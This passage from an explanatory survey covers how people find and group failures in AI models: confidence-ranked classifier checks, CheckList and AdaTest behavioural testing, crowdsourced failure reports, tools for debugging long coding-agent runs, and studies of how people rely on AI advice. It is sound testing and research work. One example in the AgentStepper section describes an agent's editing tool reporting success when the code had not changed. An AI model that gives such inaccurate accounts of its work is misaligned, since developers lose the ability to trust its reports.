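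The confidence ranking was the most efficient, but it could hide mistakes that the classifier made confidently. In one short message, the writer asked whether anybody knew about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. The message belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently filed it under computers. Of the people who had this message in their set, 19 of 23 found the mistake when the ranking favoured messages with few informative words, but only 9 of 24 found it with the confidence ranking. Groce and colleagues call such errors surprise failures. They matter a great deal to users who rely on the classifier's stated confidence, because nothing warns them to check.

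When a participant marked a message as right or wrong, the program also automatically gave the same mark to similar messages with the same predicted topic. Of the copied "right" marks, 92% were correct, but only 19% of the copied "wrong" marks were. Since 15% of all the messages were misfiled, copying "wrong" marks was hardly more accurate than marking messages wrong at random.

Part of the trouble was that participants often marked correctly filed messages as wrong. In a separate test without users, the researchers corrected some misfiled messages and retrained the classifier. Similar messages were then about twice as likely as random ones to change from wrong to right. So similar failures sometimes share a cause, but similarity alone is a poor reason to assume that another case has failed too. AdaVision avoids this problem by running the model on each similar case and letting the tester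 judge the result.

### CheckList and the tests people forget

For text, a tester doesn't need a stock of existing cases, because people can write new sentences. The difficulty is thinking of the right ones. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, provides a list of abilities that most language tasks require, such as handling negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. For each ability, the tester considers three types of test:

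- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which should not count as negative.
- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the name of a city in a complaint to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

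The tester can write a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap, and CheckList generates every combination. This lets the tester turn a single failure into hundreds of related test cases in a few minutes.

These tests could find weaknesses that did not show up in a subset of ordinary data. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to judge film reviews, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but both failed simple tests of negation. Many reviews that contain "not" also have other words that indicate the verdict, so a model can probably do well on them without understanding the negation.

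Microsoft's sentiment analysis team spent about five hours trying CheckList on its own product, which already had in-house tests for negation and emojis. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. However, the researchers helped write the code and did not report how many bugs the team found.

They also ran a controlled experiment with 18 people who had experience in language processing. Participants had two hours, including instructions, to test a version of BERT that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Six worked without guidance, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the tool for filling gaps. The averages were:

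| | No guidance | List | List and gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which is a page of reminders. People without it never tested things such as negation or the order of events. The gap-filling tool helped testers find few additional bugs, but it gave them about 200 cases per test instead of five, so they could see whether the model failed on nearly all of them or only a few.

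A test counted as a bug here if the participant rated its failures at least 3 out of 5 for severity, where 3 meant "worth investigating and fixing". Another person later rated the same failures and reached nearly identical totals, so participants do not seem to have exaggerated. But two tests that exposed the same weakness counted as two bugs.

### Language models as test writers

Thinking of variations was still slow work. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that has GPT-3 write the variations and people judge them. AdaTest shows GPT-3 about seven existing tests on a topic, runs the dozens of new tests it writes through the model being tested, and ranks them by how badly that model did. The tester looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. AdaTest then includes these in its next request so that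 GPT-3 writes more like them.

A tester can also begin this process with cases that the model gets right. One participant started with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment classifier correctly gave a probability of 0 of being positive. The probability rose to 0.28 for a suggested sentence about pizza, 0.6 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

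Ten people with a background in machine learning used AdaTest and CheckList, through similar web interfaces, to test the sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model. Each eight-minute session started from four passing tests. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, they counted about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

Another 24 people, without technical backgrounds, looked for reasonable political opinions that a moderation system wrongly flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves. They always used AdaTest second, though, so some of the gain could come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a factor of 2.5, leaving AdaTest with about a fourfold advantage.

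Half of these participants were progressive and half were conservative, and each wrote tests for both sides. Other people then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements themselves. Participants' tests for their own side passed this check about twice as often as their tests for the other side. People who write tests on behalf of a group they don't belong to can evidently produce failures that its members would never run into.

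AdaTest automatically determines which tests count as similar, so a tester with a specific suspicion has little control over where it searches. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, redesigned it around research on sensemaking, the process by which analysts turn scattered evidence into an explanation. In testing, the process has four stages, which people may go through in any order: being surprised by an output, grouping it with others, forming a hypothesis and checking it.

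The new version, AdaTest++, lets testers describe in plain words the cases they want, such as sentences about friendship. A diagram of all the topics so far shows how many tests passed and failed in each. Seeing more cases often changes people's minds about what counts as wrong, so testers can also mark a result "Not sure" and return to it later.

The researchers then watched six specialists in algorithmic harms test a sentiment classifier. One started with clearly positive and clearly negative statements, then asked for slightly positive ones when the classifier got these right. Others went straight to weaknesses they knew from earlier research, such as negation. The team turned these strategies into ready-made requests for less experienced testers. Practitioners from industry later used the finished tool on GPT-3 and a Microsoft sentiment classifier, and found failures on 26 topics, including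 some that earlier audits had rarely reported. The number of topics alone doesn't show that the redesign helped, since they might have found as many with the original AdaTest.

### Failure reports from a crowd

Many of the people who notice a model's failures are not testers. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues studied how developers could use short accounts of what went wrong. One good bug report may be enough to locate the faulty code in ordinary software, but developers of a learned model need many reports to see a pattern.

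The researchers trained a classifier that detected eyeglasses in portraits with over 99% accuracy. They showed paid online workers some of the photographs it got wrong, three at a time, and asked why it might have failed. This produced 163 reports. A program called Deblinder extracted the key phrases and mapped them by meaning, so that "frames" and "rims" formed one cluster and "helmet" and "hat" another.

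Ten people with experience of building AI systems used the map to form failure hypotheses. Seven suggested that the classifier missed glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five that it missed glasses with dark or tinted lenses, and four that it failed when the eyes were covered. Some were unsure how broad a hypothesis should be. "Hair covering the face" is easier to act on than "face obstructed", but it may leave out failures with the same cause. One participant solved this by starting with a broad hypothesis and narrowing it if the tests did not support it.

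As with the trains in snow, the reports could not confirm any of these hypotheses, because the workers had seen only failures. The suggested cause could also be wrong. The people with clear frames might all have worn them low on the nose, and the position could have caused the failures instead. Deblinder therefore gives developers two ways to check a hypothesis. They can run the classifier on new photographs of people in clear frames to see whether it does worse on them. They can also darken the frames in a photograph the classifier got wrong and see whether its answer changes, which tests the cause more directly.

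Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the classifier with 673 extra photographs, mostly of clear glasses and covered faces, the suspected weak spots. For comparison, they retrained it with 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses. The targeted photographs led to better results at almost every size of training set, though the benefit shrank as the original training set grew. This is evidence that the hypotheses were useful as a group, but we can't tell which were true because the researchers added both kinds of targeted photographs together.

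### What a longer list of bugs proves

In these experiments, people fairly consistently found more failures with help. The size of the improvement is hard to compare across studies because each counted something different. Groce and colleagues counted misfiled messages, Ribeiro and Lundberg counted failing sentences per minute, and the CheckList experiment counted tests that their writers thought serious. Fifty failing sentences might all come from one fault. AdaVision's rule of moving on after ten failures reduces this problem, but testers still decide where one topic ends and the next begins. Its list of topics includes "broom by fireplace" and "broom in closet", which could be two bugs or a single difficulty with brooms in cluttered rooms.

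A more serious limit is that finding failures and estimating how common they are require different samples. In one of Groce and colleagues' tests without users, a classifier was wrong on only 3.5% of the messages, but on 63% of those that the confidence ranking selected. The ranking was effective at finding mistakes, and someone who took 63% as the failure rate would have rejected an excellent classifier. Messages picked at random reveal far fewer mistakes, but their error rate is a fair estimate of the true rate.

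How often a user will meet a failure also depends on how common its topic is among that user's cases. Suppose a model fails on 30% of the cases in a rare topic that makes up one case in a thousand, and on 3% of the cases in a topic that makes up half of them. In every 10,000 cases, the rare topic accounts for 3 failures and the common one for 150. A tool that searches for failures will still find them much faster in the rare topic. To estimate the failure rate within a topic, the tester has to draw new cases from it without regard to the result, and count the passes as well as the failures. The 50 new images per topic that Gao and colleagues checked come close to this, although CLIP's best matches for a phrase are not a random sample of what a camera would see. Users have to work out from their own cases how common the topic is.

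Template tests have the opposite weakness. They can miss failures in sentences that users write but the templates don't generate. When the CheckList researchers tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier, it failed on 4% of clearly positive sentences and 0% of negated positive ones. Those figures were correct for the sentences that the templates generated, but two years later, people using AdaTest found many failures in the same topics. For instance, the classifier labeled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral.

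A list of bugs also reflects where the testers looked, so an area with no reported bugs may be one that nobody has tested. The specialists who tried AdaTest++ drew on weaknesses they had read about, and the unguided participants in the CheckList experiment covered fewer than half as many abilities as the guided ones. Beginners may also look in unhelpful places. Groce and colleagues simulated checks that seem natural, such as trying a typical message from each category, and found that they generally caught no more mistakes than random choice, and sometimes fewer.

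All the models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so the specific bugs are out of date, and the fivefold and tenfold gains may not carry over to current models. Where failures are rarer, testers will probably spend more time looking for the first one, which is the step that AdaVision's image search did least to speed up. But a current language model would surely write better tests than GPT-3 did.

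### Repairing a bug class

Another way to check whether failures belong together is to train the model on some of them. If that fixes others the model has not seen, they probably share a cause. Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 images from their 30 topics, and its accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. But training on 600 plain pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on the testers' topics. Accuracy also rose from 61.0% to 74.7% on 12 other weak topics left out of the training, such as curling brooms and lace sandals. The training evidently changed something broader than the bugs as the testers had defined them.

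A repair can also create a new class of bugs closely related to the old one. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a sentiment model that had wrongly judged neutral statements about immigration to be negative. The retrained model called nearly everything about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of testing found the new failures, and training on those as well corrected both kinds. In their experiments, a single round of repairs often caused failures on topics that had worked before, while repeated rounds of testing and repair rarely did.

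The overall score is a poor guide to whether such work has succeeded. ViT-H/14's overall accuracy on ImageNet was 88.4% both before and after its retraining. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, found a similar result for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They had people label new examples for its ten weakest groups, which raised average accuracy on those groups from 60.6% to 64.9%. Because the groups made up a small part of the test set, the overall score rose by only 0.16 percentage points.

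## Coding agents: finding the step where a long run went wrong

A classifier's failure is one wrong output for one input, so a testing tool can immediately look for similar inputs. A coding agent may take a hundred steps before it hands over a change that doesn't work, and several of those steps may be wrong. A developer has to find where the run went wrong before classifying the failure.

Coding agents work in cycles. An ordinary program, called the agent program or scaffold, sends a prompt to a language model. The model replies with an action, and the agent program runs the matching tool, such as a code search or a test, and puts the output in the next prompt. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study in which a typical run took several dozen cycles. Average use per run ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the agent.

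The fault may be in the model's reasoning, a badly worded prompt or a bug in the agent program, and it is often hard to tell which from the log. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that an agent can fail without any error message because of a misunderstanding many steps earlier. The same agent may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a single failed run may be due to a real fault or to chance.

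Most mistakes in a log are also harmless. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs by various kinds of agent. The annotators found 381 errors, or about eight per run, but the benchmark lists only one per run as the cause of the failure. The agents later fixed 62% of the others.

### A debugger for coding agents

Programmers have long used debuggers to pause a program at chosen points, called breakpoints, and inspect or change its data. AgentStepper, which Hutter and Pradel presented in February 2026, does this for coding agents. It pauses the agent before and after each exchange with the model or a tool. An ordinary debugger would stop at individual lines of the agent program, most of which reveal nothing about why the agent chose an action.

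It shows a run as two conversations side by side, one between the agent program and the model, the other between the agent program and its tools. A language model summarises each message in one sentence. Consecutive prompts repeat a lot of text, so the summariser also receives the previous message and focuses on what has changed. The user can open the full message when the summary isn't enough.

While the agent is paused, the user can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or the tool's output, then let the run continue. This lets them test a hypothesis about why a run failed. For example, if they suspect that a confusing test report misled the model, they can rewrite the report and see what the model does next.

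AgentStepper also saves a copy of the project after every tool call and lists the changes in order. Agents usually work on a private copy of the code and hand over only the final result, or nothing if they fail, so developers normally can't see the changes in between. Hutter and Pradel connected the tool to three existing agents by changing about 40 lines of code in each.

### The study of twelve people

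For the study, Hutter and Pradel divided twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates into two groups of six with similar experience. One group used AgentStepper, and the other read the raw logs in a standard code editor.

In the first task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run by SWE-Agent. The agent was adding a feature to a personal finance program and got stuck repeating the same edit. The questions ranged from the agent's goal to the software packages it had installed. In the other two tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in an agent program. RepairAgent's bug prevented its fixes from reaching the code, and ExecutionAgent's bug prevented it from connecting to the isolated environment where it was supposed to run tests.

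| | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Found the bug in RepairAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the bug in ExecutionAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Both bugs together | 2 of 12 (17%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The AgentStepper group had only five members for the bug tasks because the researchers excluded one person who already knew both agents.

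Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference on the bug tasks, but the raw counts are weaker evidence than that suggests. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each bug. Pooling all 22 attempts gives about 0.07, but this treats one person's two attempts as if they came from different people. The results favour AgentStepper, though the true benefit could be much smaller than 43 percentage points, or zero. The three-point difference in comprehension is too small to be informative with groups of six. The drop in frustration is large and appeared on all three tasks, but people who know they have the new tool may rate the experience more favourably.

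AgentStepper might help with these particular bugs because it lets users check the agent's record against the actual state of the project. In the RepairAgent run, the tool that edits the code reported success although the code had not changed. Someone reading the log would have had to doubt that message, while someone using AgentStepper could see that the list of changes didn't include the fix.

Both bugs were in the agent program, where a fault has a definite location, so the study doesn't show whether AgentStepper helps people find a mistake in the model's reasoning. Participants also worked from recorded runs, so the results apply to the display, not to the breakpoints or live editing.

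A better display can make information easier to find. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about agent runs using two interfaces. With the new interface, they took 90 seconds per question and were right 93% of the time, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the old one. But the questions came with hints about where to look, which someone searching for a fault doesn't have.

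### Rewinding a team of agents

Pausing an agent helps most when the user already knows where to pause. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets a user return to an earlier point in a run after seeing how it ended. Before each message, the tool saves every agent's state, including details such as which web page is open. When the user edits an old message, AGDebugger restores the state saved before that message and starts a new branch of the run, which the user can compare with the original.

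The researchers tested it on a team of five agents. One planned the work, and the others browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. The team had failed two research questions. One asked how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. The team took 71 messages to reach a wrong answer, partly because the browsing agent misread a table.

In the first part of the study, six people each diagnosed both failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that couldn't rewind. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with either version. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages and rerun the team.

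Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to get the agents to the right answer on one question. Only two succeeded. Most of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific, but some required more than the agents could do. For example, the browsing agent could carry out only one action per instruction, so telling it to visit three websites didn't work. Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. One participant told the team to solve the problem with code, and the other told it to sort the table first.

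Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had made a difference, because the agents might have behaved differently on a rerun anyway. If the agents would succeed one time in five without any edit, one success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped. Eight successes in ten reruns with the edit, against two in ten without it, would be much better evidence. AGDebugger can restore an agent's memory for a rerun, but it can't undo everything the agent did, such as sending an email.

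Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of test in *DoVer*. Their program divides a failed run into separate attempts, and a language model proposes a fault in each one. The program then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and reruns the agents. On two sets of research tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of the failed attempts into successes. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed faults, depending on how hard the tasks were, and left the rest undecided. They also found that several different edits could each fix the same run, which makes it hard to name one step where the run failed.

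### Whether there is one step to find

The decisive error is standardly defined as the earliest step at which a correct action would have saved the run. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 runs in which other researchers had labelled that step by hand, and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own decisive mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so a tool may score low partly because the labels are unreliable.

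The definition also assumes that a corrected run either succeeds or fails, while a real agent succeeds only some of the time. In October 2026, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, proposed measuring the agent's chance of success at each step. They rebuild the exact state of the project after step $t$ of a failed run, let the agent continue from there many times and count how often it succeeds. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$ and the agent may take $B$ steps in total, then

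$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left}), \qquad \text{drop at step } t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When the researchers restarted it after step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, but when they restarted it after step 6, it succeeded in none of 32. At step 6 the agent only searched for a file, but it did so because it had wrongly decided where in the code the problem lay. When asked to find the first mistake, three language models chose step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis, and a fourth chose step 49, a test run. Both steps came after the agent's chance of success had fallen to almost zero.

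Shen and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, eight times on each of 150 software problems. They studied failed runs only on problems the agent solved two to six times, because if the agent never solves a problem, a run has no chance of success to lose. They restarted each of the resulting 47 failed runs an average of 331 times.

### Labels from models and labels from a person

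Four OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and the older o3, read the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones. For each run, each model named the first mistake or said there was none. The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer in 52 of the 57 runs, and the researchers treat them as near-duplicates. Among the other pairs, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, in 21 of the 57 runs. That figure includes successful runs and cases where both models found no mistake. On the failed runs alone, they agreed in 14 of 47.

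One person with a background in software engineering and another model, Claude Opus 5.5, also labelled 30 of the failed runs. The researchers had measured the chance of success on both sides of only some of the steps that these two chose:

| Source of the labels | Labels measured | No drop in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Four OpenAI models | 162 | 107 (66%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 9 |
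| One person | 10 | 5 |

The headline figure of 66% therefore covers only labels from models. The person did somewhat better, but ten labels are far too few for a comparison. They may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers used the OpenAI models' answers to choose which steps to measure.

Some of the labelled steps counted as having no drop may have had a small one. The researchers generally restarted the agent 16 times on each side of a labelled step, so if the true chance of success is around 30%, the measured difference has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. However, the measured drop reached 20 points at only nine of the 162 labels, so the models rarely picked a step where the agent lost much of its chance of success. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller agent, 63% of the labels had no measured drop.

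The labels could still be right, because the measure compares each step with what the same agent usually does at that point, while the standard definition compares it with a correct action. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement nine times out of ten and always succeeds when it reads it correctly. Its chance of success is 10% before it reads the requirement and zero after it misreads it. The drop is only ten percentage points, yet correcting that step would save the run. A developer repairing the agent needs to know about this step, but a program that only decides whether to abandon the run just needs to detect that the chance of success is now close to zero. Choosing problems that the agent sometimes solved excluded the most extreme cases of this kind, but milder ones could remain.

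Many runs had no single step to find by either standard. Shen and colleagues classified 30 of the 47 failures as gradual, meaning that no one step accounted for half of the drop in the chance of success. In simulations based on the measured runs, even their own method identified the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. They consider it more reliable to look for the point of no return, the earliest step from which they can be confident that the chance of success stays below 15%.

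They also calculated how the expected success rate would change if a program restarted the agent from scratch at different points. Restarting where the measurements showed that a fresh start was clearly better than continuing raised the rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting wherever one of the four models had marked a mistake lowered it by three to eight percentage points.

This comparison favours the measurements, because the calculation assumes that restarting at the measured points never interrupts a run that is about to succeed. The two GPT-6 models marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs, and the calculation counts those interruptions against them. On the failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's labels gave an expected success rate of 32%, compared with 29% for the measured points. The main problem with using the newest models' labels was therefore that the models also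 flagged successful runs. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

### Automatic tools in 2026

Most tools for finding the critical step, a task called automated failure attribution, are still designed to match human labels. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) is one of the largest tests with human labels on every run. For it, 22 computer science students labelled 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. Two experts settled the disagreements.

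The best of six automatic methods found the labelled step in 24% of the runs and came within five steps in 37%. It did better on software problems, where it found the labelled step in 38%. Stronger models helped only a little. On a sample of 200 runs, the method found the step in 27% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model, and in 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-5.6 Sol read each log in one go, it found the step in 17%.

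Other results are similar. TRAJDEBUG found the exact step in 24% of software runs that averaged 120 steps, while the best model that read the log directly found it in 17%. *DeFA*, from October, was right on 53% of the runs in an older, easier collection, but on only 17% of the longest ones.

An accurate step number may matter less than it seems for getting the task done. Qi and colleagues gave an agent written advice based on its failed runs and let it try those tasks again. On 100 software problems, its success rate rose from 72% to 81% with advice from TRAJDEBUG, and to 80% with advice from a model that had only read the log. Some of both gains must come from the second try, but the comparison has no rerun without advice to show how much.

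### The work that remains for people

A tool that names the wrong step three times out of four can still save time by suggesting where to start reading. Someone then has to check the suggestion, preferably by rerunning the agent from that step rather than asking a second model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. A few dozen reruns may be enough to test one suspected step, but Shen and colleagues needed hundreds to map a whole run. They could exactly replay only about three quarters of the runs they tried, because some commands gave different output each time.

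Developers also have to get from one bad step to a class of bugs, and a step number does little to help. *RecordRoute* (November 2026) requires tools to name the type of error as well as the agent and step responsible. This would make failures easier to group, but only if the list of types includes the one that matters. A person would still have to look across many runs, including successful ones, to find out whether an agent makes the same mistake regularly.

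People who use an agent but can't repair it may gain more from knowing when to step in. In 35 of the 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first change to the code, while it was still working out what was wrong. This suggests that users should check the agent's diagnosis before letting it edit anything. The diagnosis may be hard to judge, though, because the steps with the largest drops usually looked unremarkable, and in four out of five of them the agent only read something. Shen and colleagues did not test whether a person watching at that moment would have noticed the mistake.

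## Hotel reviews: does practice at debugging improve reliance?

People who can't repair an AI system have to decide when to overrule it, and practice at finding its mistakes might make them better at this. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with a classifier that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. People who practised followed the classifier less often, although it was usually right, and did not get better at deciding when to follow it.

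### Eight exercises between two tests

The study had 234 online workers each judge two batches of ten reviews, deciding whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. They first answered alone, then saw a BERT-based classifier's answer, with the ten words that seemed to have influenced it most highlighted, and could change their own answer. The classifier was right on eight reviews in each batch, but participants did not know this. They could consult guidelines, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more concrete details about the room.

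Between the two batches, 177 participants did eight debugging exercises. In each exercise, they read a review with the classifier's answer and highlights, corrected any highlights that looked wrong, and judged whether the answer was right. The program then told them whether the answer was right and which highlights they should have changed. The other 57 participants, the control group, judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way and got no feedback.

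The classifier's answer was right in four exercises and wrong in four, and the highlights were helpful in half of each set. One group did the exercises in random order. Another saw the classifier's strengths first, starting with right answers and helpful highlights and finishing with wrong answers and unhelpful highlights. The third group did them in the opposite order.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

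Two common measures record how much people follow a system. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither shows whether following the system was the right choice.

He and colleagues therefore also used two measures that separate good advice from bad. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right:

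$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{times the person was wrong and the system right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the opposite cases:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the person kept the right answer}}{\text{times the person was right and the system wrong}}$$

Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse. To score well on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR.

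Both measures require answers that are clearly right or wrong. This suits hotel reviews, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

### Less reliance and lower accuracy

The averages before and after the exercises were:

| | All exercise groups, before | All exercise groups, after | Weaknesses first, before | Weaknesses first, after |
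|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Agreement fraction | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Switch fraction | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Participants didn't get better at estimating the classifier's accuracy either. The exercise groups thought it had been right on about 6.0 of the first ten reviews and 5.9 of the second ten, but it had been right on eight both times. In the group that saw the weaknesses first, the estimate fell from 6.0 to 5.6.

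The drop in accuracy across the exercise groups was statistically significant. So was the drop in RAIR in the weaknesses-first group, though a follow-up test did not confirm it. Both results compare the same people before and after the exercises, and people may have been tired by the second batch, since sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. When He and colleagues compared all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant differences in reliance. The evidence that the exercises did harm is therefore weak. The study gives better evidence that they brought no large benefit, but it could have missed a small one.

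Following the classifier less would have helped if people had mainly stopped accepting its wrong answers. Because there were only two possible answers, 1 − RSR is the share of cases in which people gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Before the exercises, participants switched to the classifier's answer in 38% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 36% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. Afterwards, the figures were 30% and 39%. Apparently, they could hardly tell good advice from bad either before or after the exercises. The figures for wrong advice are rough because each batch contained only two wrong answers from the classifier.

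General distrust is costly when the system is better than the person. Suppose someone gets 60% of reviews right alone and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. In ten reviews, they can expect 3.2 on which only the classifier is right and 1.2 on which only they are. If they switch in a share $s$ of all disagreements without being able to tell which advice is good, their expected score is

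$$6 + 3.2s - 1.2s = 6 + 2s$$

Any fall in $s$ lowers the score. This person would do best to accept the classifier's answer every time, which gives a score of 8, unless they could learn to recognise its mistakes.

### Why the exercises did not help

He and colleagues suggest that an early bad impression put people off the classifier. This fits the weaknesses-first group, whose RAIR fell by 14 points, compared with an average of about five in the other two exercise groups. Raees and Papangelis also list a poor first impression among the things that have harmed appropriate reliance in experiments. But the order of the exercises made no significant difference in this study. Fourteen people in the strengths-first group reached at least 80% accuracy in the second batch without agreeing with the classifier every time, compared with nine in each of the other exercise groups and 11 in the control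 group, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also suggest that people were overconfident in their own judgment. But on average, participants thought that about 6.5 of their ten final answers were right, and 6.4 were. Their main mistake was to underestimate the classifier. They also became less confident when it disagreed with them, even if they kept their own answer. Overconfidence may have mattered more for the weakest quarter of participants, who misjudged their own scores by 2.2 answers on average, compared with about 1.4 for everyone else.

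A simpler explanation for the low estimates is that people without feedback judge a system by how often it agrees with them. The person in the example above would initially agree with the classifier on only 56% of reviews, which is close to the accuracy participants estimated. This would also explain why the least accurate quarter of participants thought the classifier had been right on 4.7 of the first ten reviews, while the most accurate quarter said 6.9.

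The exercises also gave people a reason to distrust the classifier. It was wrong in half of them, but on only a fifth of the reviews in the two batches. The researchers did this deliberately, to encourage a critical attitude and avoid giving away the real accuracy. Anyone who took the exercises as typical would sensibly have relied on the classifier less. Making it right in 80% of the exercises would have removed this problem, but eight exercises would have contained only one or two mistakes to study. Another option would be to keep the extra mistakes and tell people how often the classifier is really wrong.

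A more basic problem is that the exercises did not show people which reviews the classifier tended to get wrong. The researchers picked exercises by whether the highlights were helpful, and left it to chance whether the classifier's answer was right. They took the feedback on highlights from their own corrections, which followed the guidelines. A participant could learn, for instance, that the word "hotel" should count as neutral, but not what kind of review the classifier tended to get wrong. With only eight exercises, participants had little chance of working this out.

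### Descriptions shown beside doubtful cases

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told some people directly where an AI system tended to fail. They recruited 225 online workers to judge hotel reviews, satellite photographs or pictures of birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw the system's answers, and a third saw the answers with a short note beside any case of a kind that the system often got wrong. For example, the note beside a review with more than three exclamation marks gave the system's accuracy on such reviews as 20%.

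The researchers simulated the AI system so that they could control its mistakes. Each person judged 30 cases. The system was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, although the researchers told everyone it was 90%.

People who had both the answers and the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. But on all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the answers, so the overall scores don't show that the notes helped.

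The best evidence for the notes comes from people's results on a pair of similar woodpeckers. People were significantly less accurate on these birds when they saw the system's answers, because they accepted its mistakes. Adding the notes significantly improved their accuracy. On the satellite photographs, people were already right about 90% of the time alone and could spot the system's mistakes without help.

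The notes made no detectable difference on the hotel reviews they described. Cabrera and colleagues think that people did not know whether to override the system even when they knew it was probably wrong. When there are only two possible answers, a system that is right 20% of the time is still useful, because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the system on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the two kinds where it was weak would have got 26 of the 30 right, compared with 22 for following it every time. Telling people in the notes to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

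The researchers also noticed that people with notes seemed to follow the system more on cases without a note, where it was nearly always right. The opposite happened after the debugging exercises. A warning about specific cases may make the rest seem safer, but the difference between the two groups with AI answers was not significant on these cases either.

### Rules taught in advance

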